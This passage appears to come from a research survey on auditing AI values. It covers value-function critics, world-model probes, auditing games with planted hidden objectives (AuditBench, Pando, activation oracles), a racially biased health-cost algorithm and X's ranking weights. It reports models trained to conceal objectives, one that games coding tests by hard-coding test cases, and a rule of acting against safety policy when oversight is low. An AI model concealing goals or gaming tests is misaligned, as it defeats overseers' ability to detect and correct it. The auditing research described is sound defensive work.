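That estimate comes from a value function, or critic, which many agents learn alongside the policy. The critic predicts how much reward the agent will collect from the current state onwards, and training uses this prediction to improve the policy. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) studied the critic of an agent that plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The game has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a sword, and the agent earns 1 point the first time it completes each one. It also gains 0.1 points for each unit of health it recovers and loses 0.1 for each unit it loses.

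The experiments changed one feature of a scene, kept everything else the same and compared the critic's predictions. This changes the agent's observations, not its activations, so it shows what the critic responds to but not how the network computes the response.

A player can collect a diamond only with an iron pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues took 3,483 scenes from just before the agent collected a diamond and made four versions of each, with the diamond and the pickaxe each present or absent. The critic gave its highest prediction to the version with both in 95.61% of cases, compared with 25% by chance, so it had evidently learned more than that diamonds go with points. It also gave a ripe plant a higher prediction than an unripe one in 99.31% of cases. In 82.25% of cases, visible water added most to the prediction when the agent was both thirsty and in poor health.

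The critic's predictions start high and fall towards zero as fewer achievements remain. Since the agent has no memory, Naderi and colleagues investigated how the critic tracks progress. They took an early and a late scene from each of 10,000 episodes and swapped the inventories (the tools and materials the agent carries). In 89.1% of episodes, the late inventory lowered the prediction in both scenes. The critic uses the inventory as a measure of progress, although the reward has no term for carrying things.

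The critic tends to predict fewer future points when the agent has tools. This works well in training, because an agent with an iron pickaxe has already earned the points for making one. But an agent that started with a full set of tools would presumably get a low prediction even though it still had nearly all its points to earn. The same tendency can distort predictions even in ordinary play. A player needs a wood pickaxe to collect stone, yet the critic typically gives a scene with stone a lower value when the agent has the pickaxe.

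The agent also ended 69% of its episodes by walking into lava. Reward arithmetic is enough to explain this, though Naderi and colleagues describe the agent as depressed. Once the agent has collected the available achievements, it can gain reward only by losing health and recovering it. With a discount factor of 0.99, losing a unit of health and regaining it ten steps later is worth −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰, or about −0.01. Starving loses more reward, while walking into lava ends the episode without losing any. An extra penalty of 2 points for dying stopped the behaviour, and the agent became better at the two hardest achievements.

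The lava problem is an implied commitment because a careful reader of the rules could have predicted it. The inventory habit is a learned commitment that nobody could have read from the formula. The critic's predictions were only a partial guide to the lava problem. In 71.84% of cases, the prediction was negative just before the agent stepped into the lava. In the rest, it did not indicate that ending the episode would be an improvement.

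A policy can diverge even more sharply from its critic. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's predictions were highest next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. When they made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times, moving away from the place where those predictions were highest. Someone who read only the critic would have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall.

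A critic's prediction combines how good a state is with how well this agent will handle it. A low prediction when the agent is next to a dangerous animal could mean that the rules penalise injuries heavily or that the agent fights badly.

### Learned world models

None of these agents has a separate component for predicting its surroundings, although Richens and colleagues' theorem implies that a sufficiently general agent must have learned to predict them somewhere. Dreamer, a family of agents that *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026) treats as the standard in its field, has such a component by design. According to *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025), Dreamer compresses its observations into a latent state, which is a list of numbers, and learns to predict the next latent state for each action. A learned reward model scores the predicted futures,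 and the policy trains on them.

An engineer can point to the parts of Dreamer that predict the world and the reward, as in the hand-labelled models of active inference, but the numbers that pass between them (the latent state) are unlabelled. DreamerV3, a recent version, also learns to reconstruct what it observed, so an overseer can turn an imagined state back into a picture, though the picture may leave out things in the state that affect the predicted reward. According to *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026), models can also learn different latent states for the same environment depending on their training objective, so an overseer can't assume that an interpretation of one model applies to another.

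Probes can recover some of the contents of a learned world model. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, tested two learned models of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. In Breakout, linear probes recovered the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 in one model and 0.81 in the other, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Probes on the raw pixels scored below 0. The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score are weaker evidence of what the models learned, because probes could read those from the pixels too.

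Zhang also pushed one model's activations along the directions the probes had found, and harder pushes changed the predictions more. Harder pushes in almost any direction would probably do the same. A better test would be to check whether the predicted ball moved to the intended place, as Bush and colleagues did when they checked that their agent took the intended route.

Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the agent relies on the information the probe recovers. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compared four versions of a world model on a block-pushing task. Probes recovered the task state almost equally well from all four, with R² differing by less than 0.03, but success rates ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a navigation task, where probes did at least as well on the model that was worse for planning.

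The imagined futures may also be wrong. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call a model faithful if its latent state keeps all the information about the true state and

f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

where s is the true state, a is an action, f is what really happens next, r converts a true state into a latent one, and f̂ is the model's prediction. In words, encoding the present and then predicting should give the same result as letting the action happen and encoding what follows.

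Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested DreamerV3 and two other systems on three very simple tasks, such as swinging a pole upright on a moving cart. None of the three systems had a faithful world model, but DreamerV3 and one of the others still earned high rewards. On the cart task, when the systems learned from images, their predictions diverged from the real motion within 0.6 seconds. The researchers suggest that the policy and the value function may make up for errors in the world model. If so, an overseer who read the agent's imagined future would learn something false about the world and perhaps little about why the agent acts as it does.

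### Choosing what to look for

A probe detects only what researchers train it to detect. Bush and colleagues looked for directions of movement because they expected a planner to use them, and they would not have noticed an objective they hadn't thought of. The Crafter tests likewise need an expert to say beforehand which scene should be worth more. This is a serious limitation for finding value commitments, because the ones an overseer most needs to find may be ones nobody expected.

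A successful probe can also mislead. Taufeeque and colleagues found that earlier Sokoban probes relied partly on channels that merely correlated with the plan. Edits based on such a probe for the agent's own movements worked 20.7% of the time, compared with 53.2% for edits to the channels they had identified by hand. A probe can also fail even when the information is present. In one layer of a Breakout model, Zhang found that a linear probe predicted the ball's position less accurately than guessing the average, while a small neural network recovered it with an R² of 0.91.

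Researchers who inspect a whole network don't have to choose concepts in advance, but Taufeeque and colleagues still could not label 21 of the 96 channels in their small network. Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders on reward models, but they still have to interpret the features the autoencoders produce.

These studies recovered plans, intermediate goals, predicted rewards and proxies, but not a complete ranking of outcomes for any agent. The maze agent had only two known goals, and the best formula for predicting which one it would choose was wrong in more than one maze in six. The Sokoban plans show where each box will go, but not which boxes the agent would give up if it could not deliver all four.

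Predicting behaviour in new situations is also difficult, but knowing the mechanism can help. Taufeeque and colleagues' agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. They knew which weights extend a route, so they multiplied those weights by 1.4, and the agent then solved a level on a 40 × 40 board.

Some of the findings hold beyond a single network. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same planning mechanisms in four more training runs, and Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a different type of network. The main Crafter results, however, come from one training run. In all the Sokoban work, each square of the board has its own activations, so the researchers knew where to look. That advantage is unusual, and a language model that books flights or edits code doesn't offer it.

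*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) observes that most successful explanations of this kind come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and that the mechanisms behind agents' failures in realistic settings remain largely unknown. An auditor of an agent in a realistic setting would also often lack an exact reward like the one that let Taufeeque and colleagues notice that the penalty for each step was missing.

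## Auditing experiments on language models with planted objectives

To test whether an audit works, researchers further train an ordinary language model to pursue an objective they have chosen, then ask auditors who don't know the objective to find it. They call the model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology, and the exercise an auditing game. A model that reveals its objective when asked would be a poor test, so they usually train it not to, though some training methods work better than others.

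Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced the game in 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to give the answers that reward models score highly, including answers that score highly only because the reward models are wrong. For example, if reward models gave higher scores to answers with headers, the model would add headers whether or not they helped the reader. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model and three found the objective.

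So an audit can succeed, but one model and four teams are too few to show which tools were responsible. The teams also couldn't repeat the audit, because they already knew the model's objective. Later studies mostly replace the human auditors with AI agents, which start each audit with no memory of earlier ones and can investigate hundreds of models.

### Ways of reading activations

A black-box auditor can only send text to the model and read its replies. A white-box auditor can also examine or change the model's activations, and five methods of doing so recur in these studies.

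A sparse autoencoder turns the model's activations for each word into a few labelled features, such as "criticism of government", that the auditor can read. Other researchers have used sparse autoencoders on preference data and reward models.

A language model converts the activations of its final layer into a probability for each possible next word. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer, which gives a rough idea of which next words are likely partway through the model's computation.

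Steering changes a model's activations while it writes. To steer towards honesty, for instance, researchers record the activations for honest and dishonest answers, subtract the dishonest set from the honest one, and add the difference back in at every word. Auditors can then compare the steered answer with the normal one.

Gradient attribution measures how much the model's preference for one answer over another would change if part of the input changed slightly. If a loan decision depends heavily on the applicant's postcode, the postcode gets a high score.

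An activation oracle is a copy of the language model trained to take activations as input and answer questions about them in English. An auditor can ask it about the audited model's objective.

### Fifty-six models and one investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Some concern whose interests count. One model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another withholds information from users who might harm animals, and a third gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, where several members of the team work. Other behaviours are just habits, such as growing more excitable as a conversation goes on.

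The researchers planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways. They trained half of the models on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, and the other half on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which an assistant had shown it. For each behaviour and training method, they made two models, one harder to question than the other, for a total of 56.

The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if another language model judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour. It investigated every target 16 times with each tool, or 896 times in all:

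| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing as the user, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the answer, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of 50 conversations from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
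| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. In text completion, the target continues a fragment of ordinary text instead of replying to a message. In another, it writes the user's next message. These tools helped only when an auxiliary model wrote a varied batch of prompts and gave the investigator all the results.

White-box tools helped with some models. In the easiest group, the investigator succeeded 46.9% of the time on average across the five white-box tools, compared with 40.2% with chat alone. On models that were harder to question, its success rate was 3 to 4 percentage points lower with these tools than without them. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens provided little benefit in any group.

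Ten guesses is generous, since several of the behaviours, such as flattery and invented citations, are common chatbot faults. The scoring can also be too strict, because Llama presumably had other faults before anyone planted one, and an investigator that found only those would score nothing.

The method of planting made a large difference. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time in the two groups trained on documents. The four groups are the same size, so the overall rate of 58.0% implies a rate of only about 31% in the two groups trained on demonstrations. The documents are, in effect, thousands of reports about the model's own behaviour, so a model trained on them may well write another when it continues a stray piece of text, whereas the demonstrations never describe the behaviour. In the hardest group, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points,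 and nine of the 12 made the investigator do worse.

A model that picks up a value from human raters' choices learns it from examples, not from a written description. The lower figure is therefore probably the better guide to how these tools would do on that kind of commitment.

### Why good evidence often went unused

Before giving their tools to the investigator, Sheshadri and colleagues tested separately whether the tools' output contained real clues. Many tools that passed this test didn't raise the investigator's success rate, a discrepancy the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

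Part of the problem was that the investigator didn't make full use of its tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never tried it. When it could choose the first words of the target's answer, it often chose words the target would probably have written anyway.

Some tools also misled the investigator. Under honesty steering, the target often claimed to have faults it didn't have, and the investigator spent its time on those. The Petri summaries came largely from scenarios about dramatic sabotage. Investigators that read them questioned the target about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them used the questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the target had a self-preservation goal. The summaries helped the investigator find one behaviour that takes several turns to appear, deferring to users who are wrong. It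 found this in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries and 17 with chat alone. But the summaries lowered its success with the animal welfare models from 60 runs to 37.

The investigator often missed the right idea even when it had relevant clues. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, which points almost directly at the trick, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, the Petri summaries plainly described the target's rising enthusiasm, but the investigator reported flattery instead.

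Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a better investigator might close much of this gap. Their agent ran on a small model from 2025, and a careful person would have understood the evidence it misread. Still, an overseer who adopts an interpretability tool because it finds the right features could get worse audits.

### When the model can explain itself

One of the AuditBench behaviours was scepticism about laws to regulate AI. In the easiest version of the model with this behaviour, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs using generated prompts and no access to activations, compared with eight using a sparse autoencoder, a white-box method, and one using chat alone.

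Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this problem the elicitation confounder. If good questions would have revealed the behaviour anyway, a study that compares a white-box tool with poor questions gives the tool too much credit. They express the point as a limit on how much a tool can add:

0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Acc is the best possible accuracy in predicting the model's answer Y to a new input X. D is the record of earlier questions and answers, V is the model's own explanation, W is the tool's output, and I is the information about Y that W adds to X, D and V. If the explanation gives the model's rule in full, I is zero and the tool can't raise Acc. If I is 0.02 in natural-log units, the tool can raise Acc by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points.

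To control for this, Zhong and colleagues trained 720 small models (versions of Gemma 2 with about 2 billion parameters) to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy. It sees ten facts, and its rule might be to say yes when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A third of the models learned to explain their true rule and a third learned to give a confident explanation that cites entirely different facts. The rest learned only to answer. The auditor, again a language model, saw ten decisions and the output of at most one tool, and then had to predict 90 more. The table shows the percentage it predicted correctly:

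| What the auditor saw besides ten decisions | Models that don't explain | Models that explain truthfully | Models that explain falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching, a refined form of gradient attribution | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
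| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model's explanation of itself was true, no white-box method did better than reading the explanation. When the explanation was false or missing, the two gradient methods added about 3 to 5 points. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing (which maps the chain of features linking input to output) gave no reliable gain.

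A fairly simple program with no access to activations scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5, about the same as plain gradient attribution. It was told that the rule was a decision tree, and it took a vote among sampled trees that fitted the ten decisions. Knowing the form of the objective helped roughly as much as seeing the gradients, but an auditor of an ordinary language model doesn't know the form.

To find out why most of the tools failed, Zhong and colleagues measured how much of the variation in each tool's scores depended on which fact was being scored, and how much on whether the hidden rule used that fact. For relevance patching, 3.4% depended on which fact it was and 55.5% on whether the rule used it. For the logit lens, the figures were 46.8% and 2.3%. The logit lens would, for example, give a car's colour a high score because the model represents colours strongly, whether or not colour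 affects the decision. The analysis covered one scenario and five of its ten facts. If the result holds more widely, an overseer could find a clear representation of "risk to the user" in a model and still not know whether the model takes that risk into account.

Relevance patching was much better at showing which facts mattered than how they mattered. For models that gave no explanations, it raised the auditor's score for naming the right facts from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100, while accuracy rose by less than 5 points. The auditor often identified that the rule used the estimated risk but not that the threshold was 70, and the threshold is usually what people disagree about in a value commitment.

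On the hardest rules, which test four facts, every method scored between 57% and 61%. Such a rule has 16 possible paths, so ten decisions leave at least six unseen. The mix of yes and no answers was only roughly even, so always giving the more common answer could score up to 60%. Zhong and colleagues chose the ten decisions at random, and an auditor that could choose its own questions would presumably do better. They also had an AI coding agent spend about 25 hours and $600 trying to improve the auditor. It ran 78 experiments and gained 1 or 2 points over relevance patching.

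### Methods with better results

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, report more encouraging test results. They trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to reconstruct the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. None came from a model with a planted behaviour.

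One test used 20 models that play a guessing game, giving hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. With models that follow hidden instructions, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%. Across four tasks, the best oracles matched or beat every white-box method, and on three of them they also matched or beat the best black-box method.

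The fourth task is the closest to finding a value. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on ordinary conversation mixed with risky financial advice, bad medical advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. An auditor who received the oracle's answers scored 2 out of 5 on average, the same as with an existing method. A score of 2 means the auditor identified the subject, such as finance. A higher score required noticing that something was wrong with the model. Karvonen and colleagues doubt this was possible, because most of the models behaved well outside that subject.

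An activation oracle also gives wrong answers, and these sound as confident as the right ones because it isn't trained to express doubt. It doesn't show how it reached its answers either. An overseer who relied on one would be in much the same position as a reader who depends on a language model to translate an active inference model. In AuditBench, activation oracles were among the best white-box tools, but they beat chat alone on only eight of the 14 behaviours.

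Wu and Che (2026) look for what makes one model different from others in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*. They train a single sparse autoencoder on the activations of four language models, which gives a shared list of features, or atlas. To audit a new model, they describe its activations as well as they can using the atlas, then train a second, smaller autoencoder on what is left over. An objective that only the new model has should appear in this remainder, separated from thousands of ordinary features.

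Wu and Che planted three objectives in versions of Mistral and Qwen, two families of open models. The objectives were to promote an imaginary dessert brand, to defend Ptolemy's astronomy, and to insert praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Their method ranked a feature for the planted objective first in all six runs. On Mistral, an ordinary sparse autoencoder ranked its best match 12th, and a method that compares two models ranked its best match ninth. When they suppressed the six most relevant directions in the activations, the models stopped promoting the objective.

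But Wu and Che ranked the features by how much more active they were on prompts that brought out the objective than on prompts that didn't. Someone who already has prompts on which the model keeps recommending Lunaria Mousse has little need for an autoencoder to learn that the model is promoting a dessert. The method would be more useful when people can see that a model behaves oddly on some subject but can't say what is odd about it.

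A third approach needs no activations from the suspect model. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) told a model that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity to do so, and should therefore be helpful. He then removed any answer that looked suspicious, which left ordinary advice about everyday dilemmas, such as what to do about a lazy member of a study group.

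Amram gave each answer x to the base model, the version of the same language model before its training as an assistant, and computed

Λ(x) = log P(x | A) − log P(x | B)

where A is a description of an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user and B is a neutral description. A single answer may reveal almost nothing, but the scores add up. If 30 answers have an average Λ of 0.1, the total is 3, and the whole set is about 20 times as probable under A as under B. With sets of 30, the method separated the secretly hostile model from a normal one with an AUC of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4.1, asked directly which assistant had written the answers, scored 0.48, and the model that had written them scored 0.36.

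The result is striking because both assistants had every reason to give the same advice. But it depends on a good guess, since the auditor has to write description A in advance, and Amram's is close to the wording of the secret instruction. The intention also came from an instruction rather than from training, although in a further test some of the signal survived when a second model learned from the first one's answers.

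### How realistic planted objectives are

In all these studies, researchers planted the objective, usually through brief extra training on a single theme. Julian Minder and colleagues showed in 2025 that subtracting the original model's activations from the modified model's, even on unrelated text, often reveals that theme. Ordinary training mixes thousands of subjects and may not leave such a clear trace.

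Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method affects how easily tools find a planted quirk. They planted three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in any military conversation. They used seven methods for each quirk, which gave 61 models, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Any difference in how easily a tool found the quirk should then come from the training method, not the strength of the behaviour.

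The most realistic method used OLMo 2, a model whose developers have published all its training data. Szablewski and colleagues altered some of the data for the stage at which OLMo learns from preferences between answers, to fit the quirk, and reran the whole stage. A model could pick up a taste for Italian food from its human raters in much the same way. These quirks were often harder for the tools to detect than ones added afterwards. The tools did worse still on most of another 96 models, which had learned a quirk only by imitating the answers of a model that already had it.

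Apart from this, Szablewski and colleagues found no ranking of training methods that held across quirks, tools and base models. A tool could look excellent on one version of a model and useless on another that behaved the same way. They left sparse autoencoders out of their main results because these gave little valid signal.

The evidence so far suggests that planted objectives are too easy to find, but Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, report that the extra training used to plant an objective can damage a model, and that the damage can hide the objective. They examined two of the cake-baking models, which showed their false beliefs equally often. In ordinary conversation, one replied normally and the other repeated itself. The logit lens showed more words about the planted beliefs in the model that replied normally. Across 19 models from the same collection,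 the logit lens did better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76).

The Pando models had a similar problem. Those that learned only to answer yes or no scored about 14% lower than the original model on a test of general conversation, and their step-by-step reasoning was often recognisably different from the original's. One of them gave no explanation when asked for one. Wang and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to retrain 80 of them to follow the same rules, which did less damage. The logit lens tended to improve more on models that regained more of their general ability. Damage to the models may therefore explain some of the logit lens's poor results in Pando.

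Wang and colleagues then built models with a more realistic fault. Each model gives biased answers to medical questions by diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, or prescribing low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor received ten biased answers from each of 163 models and questioned each model further. It found the racial bias most often and the age bias least often. White-box tools helped it find the racial bias, but steering made it worse at finding the age bias.

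The best predictor of an audit's success without white-box tools was whether the model mentioned the bias when it reasoned aloud (a correlation of 0.79). Damage to the model was not consistently related to success. Models with the racial bias revealed more of it if they had kept more of their medical knowledge, while models with the gender bias revealed less of it if they conversed better. Wang and colleagues point out that all these findings are correlations, and they haven't shown that repairing a model changes what an auditor can find.

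Researchers therefore cannot correct for the artificiality of planted objectives simply by discounting the results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which measures how much interpretability tools help an agent predict a model's answers, reports that it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models trained in many different ways, which would at least reveal the tools that work on only one kind of model.

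These games also provide little evidence about false alarms. All 56 AuditBench models had something to find, and a success rate counts only correct guesses, so it can't show how often the investigator would report a hidden objective in a model that has none. The false confessions under honesty steering suggest that this could happen often. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, recommend checking that every interpretability method finds nothing when there is nothing to discover, such as in a network with random weights. The equivalent for an auditing game would be to include some models with nothing planted in them, without telling the auditors which they are. The auditors would then be in the same position as an overseer examining a company's model, who doesn't know whether it has a hidden objective.

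Several of these methods look for what changed between an original model and its retrained version, so they would miss some value commitments that both versions share. Llama's preference for words such as "freedom", for instance, was there before it was retrained as a reward model and was still there afterwards, so subtracting one set of activations from the other would largely remove it. Wu and Che acknowledge that their atlas has the same limitation on a larger scale. It treats whatever all the reference models share as normal, so it would miss a commitment that every developer had made.

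## Value commitments in deployed systems

Commercial systems don't contain objectives planted for auditors to find, so auditors can't check their conclusions against a known answer. They sometimes have records of how a system treated people. In one American case, outside researchers had both these records and the written objective, and they traced a serious harm to a single design choice.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

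Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the hospitals and insurers use software to select the patients most likely to benefit. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that one of the most widely used tools favoured White patients over equally ill Black patients, even though its designers had excluded race from the data it used.

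The software uses a year of each patient's insurance claims (diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs) to produce a risk score. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% were automatically put forward for the programme. If a patient scored below that but above the 55th percentile, their doctor received their details and considered whether to enrol them.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients with their medical records. At the 97th percentile, where automatic selection begins, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

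The researchers could explain the gap because they knew the designers had trained the software to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But a Black patient cost $1,801 a year less, on average, than a White patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues list several possible reasons, including the difficulty of getting to a clinic or taking time off work, distrust of the health system, and doctors' own prejudices. Whatever the reason, software that predicts costs accurately will tend to score a Black patient lower than an equally ill White one.

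An auditor who checked the software only against its own objective would have found almost no bias. An auditor who read the objective might have suspected a problem from the word "costs", but would have needed the medical records to work out how large it was. The choice of cost was a stated commitment, while its effect on Black patients was an implied one that also depended on facts about American health care.

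To find out how much the choice mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new predictors on the hospital's data. They used the same method each time, again without race, and changed only the label, meaning the outcome the software learns to predict. The table describes the patients each predictor put in its top 3%:

| Label | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
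|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the label from total costs to the number of chronic conditions nearly doubles the share of Black patients in the selected group, and that group then accounts for about a quarter less of the spending. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of costs reasonable, since the programmes exist partly to save money. A hospital that mainly wants to save money should probably choose a different label from one that mainly wants to help the sickest patients. Counting conditions isn't neutral either, because it gives arthritis the same weight as heart failure.

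The study's larger and best-known figure comes from a simulation that replaced White patients just above the automatic cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year after the software scored them, data that would not have been available when the scores were produced. The result is therefore a better measure of the gap than a forecast of what a new label would achieve.

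Doctors did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. Their share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with the same scores, and 26.9% if it had used the chronic-conditions predictor to choose the sickest patients at each score.

The researchers worked independently and contacted the manufacturer only after they finished. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A trial label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758, without changing the learning method or the input data.

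### How X weighs a reply against a report

Social networks also rank by prediction, but they combine many predictions into one score. When someone opens X, its software estimates how likely that reader is to like each candidate post, reply to it, report it and so on, and then computes

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where each p is the predicted probability of an action and each w is a weight that the company has chosen. Posts with higher scores generally appear higher in the feed.

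Twitter, as X was then called, published its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote that the weights in the recommendation formula were the most important thing the company had revealed, and that no major platform had published such a formula before. Twitter had to publish the weights separately because it adjusted them too often to keep them in the code.

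Twitter's first list of recommendation weights made a reply worth 27 retweets, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. Twitter then revised the list, and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives the new figure as 13.5. Ideasmarkit's *Twitter Ranking Factors & Process 2023* (2023) also lists penalties, including −369 for a user report.

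In January 2026, X released the code of a new system, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised an updated version with notes every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The probabilities now come from a network based on Grok, the language model made by Musk's company xAI. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the guide that accompanies the code, describes an update in May that let outsiders run the main steps from start to finish. But Glitchwire's *X Open-Sources Its Algorithm Again* (2026) reported that readers still couldn't tell the exact ratios between the weights, which made the trade-offs harder to read in that period than in 2023.

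A further update apparently restored the weights. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an outsider's walkthrough of the code written with help from AI, found them in a configuration file. Here are some of them beside the revised weights of 2023:

| What the system predicts | Weight in 2023 | Weight in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| A report | −369 | −234 |
| Each second spent looking at the post | none | 0.004 |

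Anyone with these lists can work out some of the trade-offs. A 0.1% chance that the reader would report a post cancelled out a 2.7% chance of a reply under the 2023 weights, and cancels out a 4.7% chance under the 2026 weights. But for original posts between people who follow each other, a reply now has a weight of 20, so a 0.1% chance of a report cancels out only a 1.2% chance of a reply.

The last row of the table reflects a change in what X counts as good. In 2023, Narayanan was pleased that the formula didn't seem to reward time spent looking at a post, because people can't help staring at trashy content they would never share. (It did reward clicking on a post and staying for two minutes, as Ideasmarkit notes.) A post now gains 0.12 points if the system expects a reader to look at it for 30 seconds, the same as it gains for a 2.4% chance of a reply.

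But the size of a weight doesn't show how important the action is to X. JOPR explains that the formula multiplies each weight by the probability that a particular reader will take that action, not by the number of likes or reports the post has already received. The designers give rare actions large weights so that they have any effect at all. Some readers were therefore wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude that one report cancels out 468 likes. Suppose a typical post has a 5% chance of a like and a 0.01% chance of a report. The like then adds 0.025 points and the report subtracts 0.023, so the two matter about equally. To judge how strongly X discourages posts that people report, an outsider would need to know how the predicted probabilities vary, and those depend on private data.

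The new system also has many more parts. It predicts about sixty things, and further rules adjust the total. Posts from strangers keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts from people the reader follows. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5%, and a third keeps 43.75%. Each rule is a readable commitment, and an outsider can learn more from them together than from the 2023 list. The individual exchange rates are about as easy to calculate as they were in 2023, but the additional parts make it harder to predict how changing one rate would affect somebody's feed.

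Narayanan argues that releasing code cannot reveal the effect of a score, because that effect depends on how people respond to their feeds and how the system then learns from their responses. In 2023, the code showed that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by 2 to 4, but it did not show how many more people saw those posts as a result, which only the company could find out by experiment.

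Omissions are easier to find. The predictions JOPR describes all concern what the reader will do, so the score leaves out the person a post is about and whether the reader will later be glad to have seen it. X has separate rules for removing or hiding posts, and these may protect some of the people the score leaves out.

### Turning activations into English

Anthropic can't publish a list like X's for Claude, because training spreads the model's priorities across billions of unlabelled numbers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a way to translate some of those numbers into sentences. They work at Anthropic and used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

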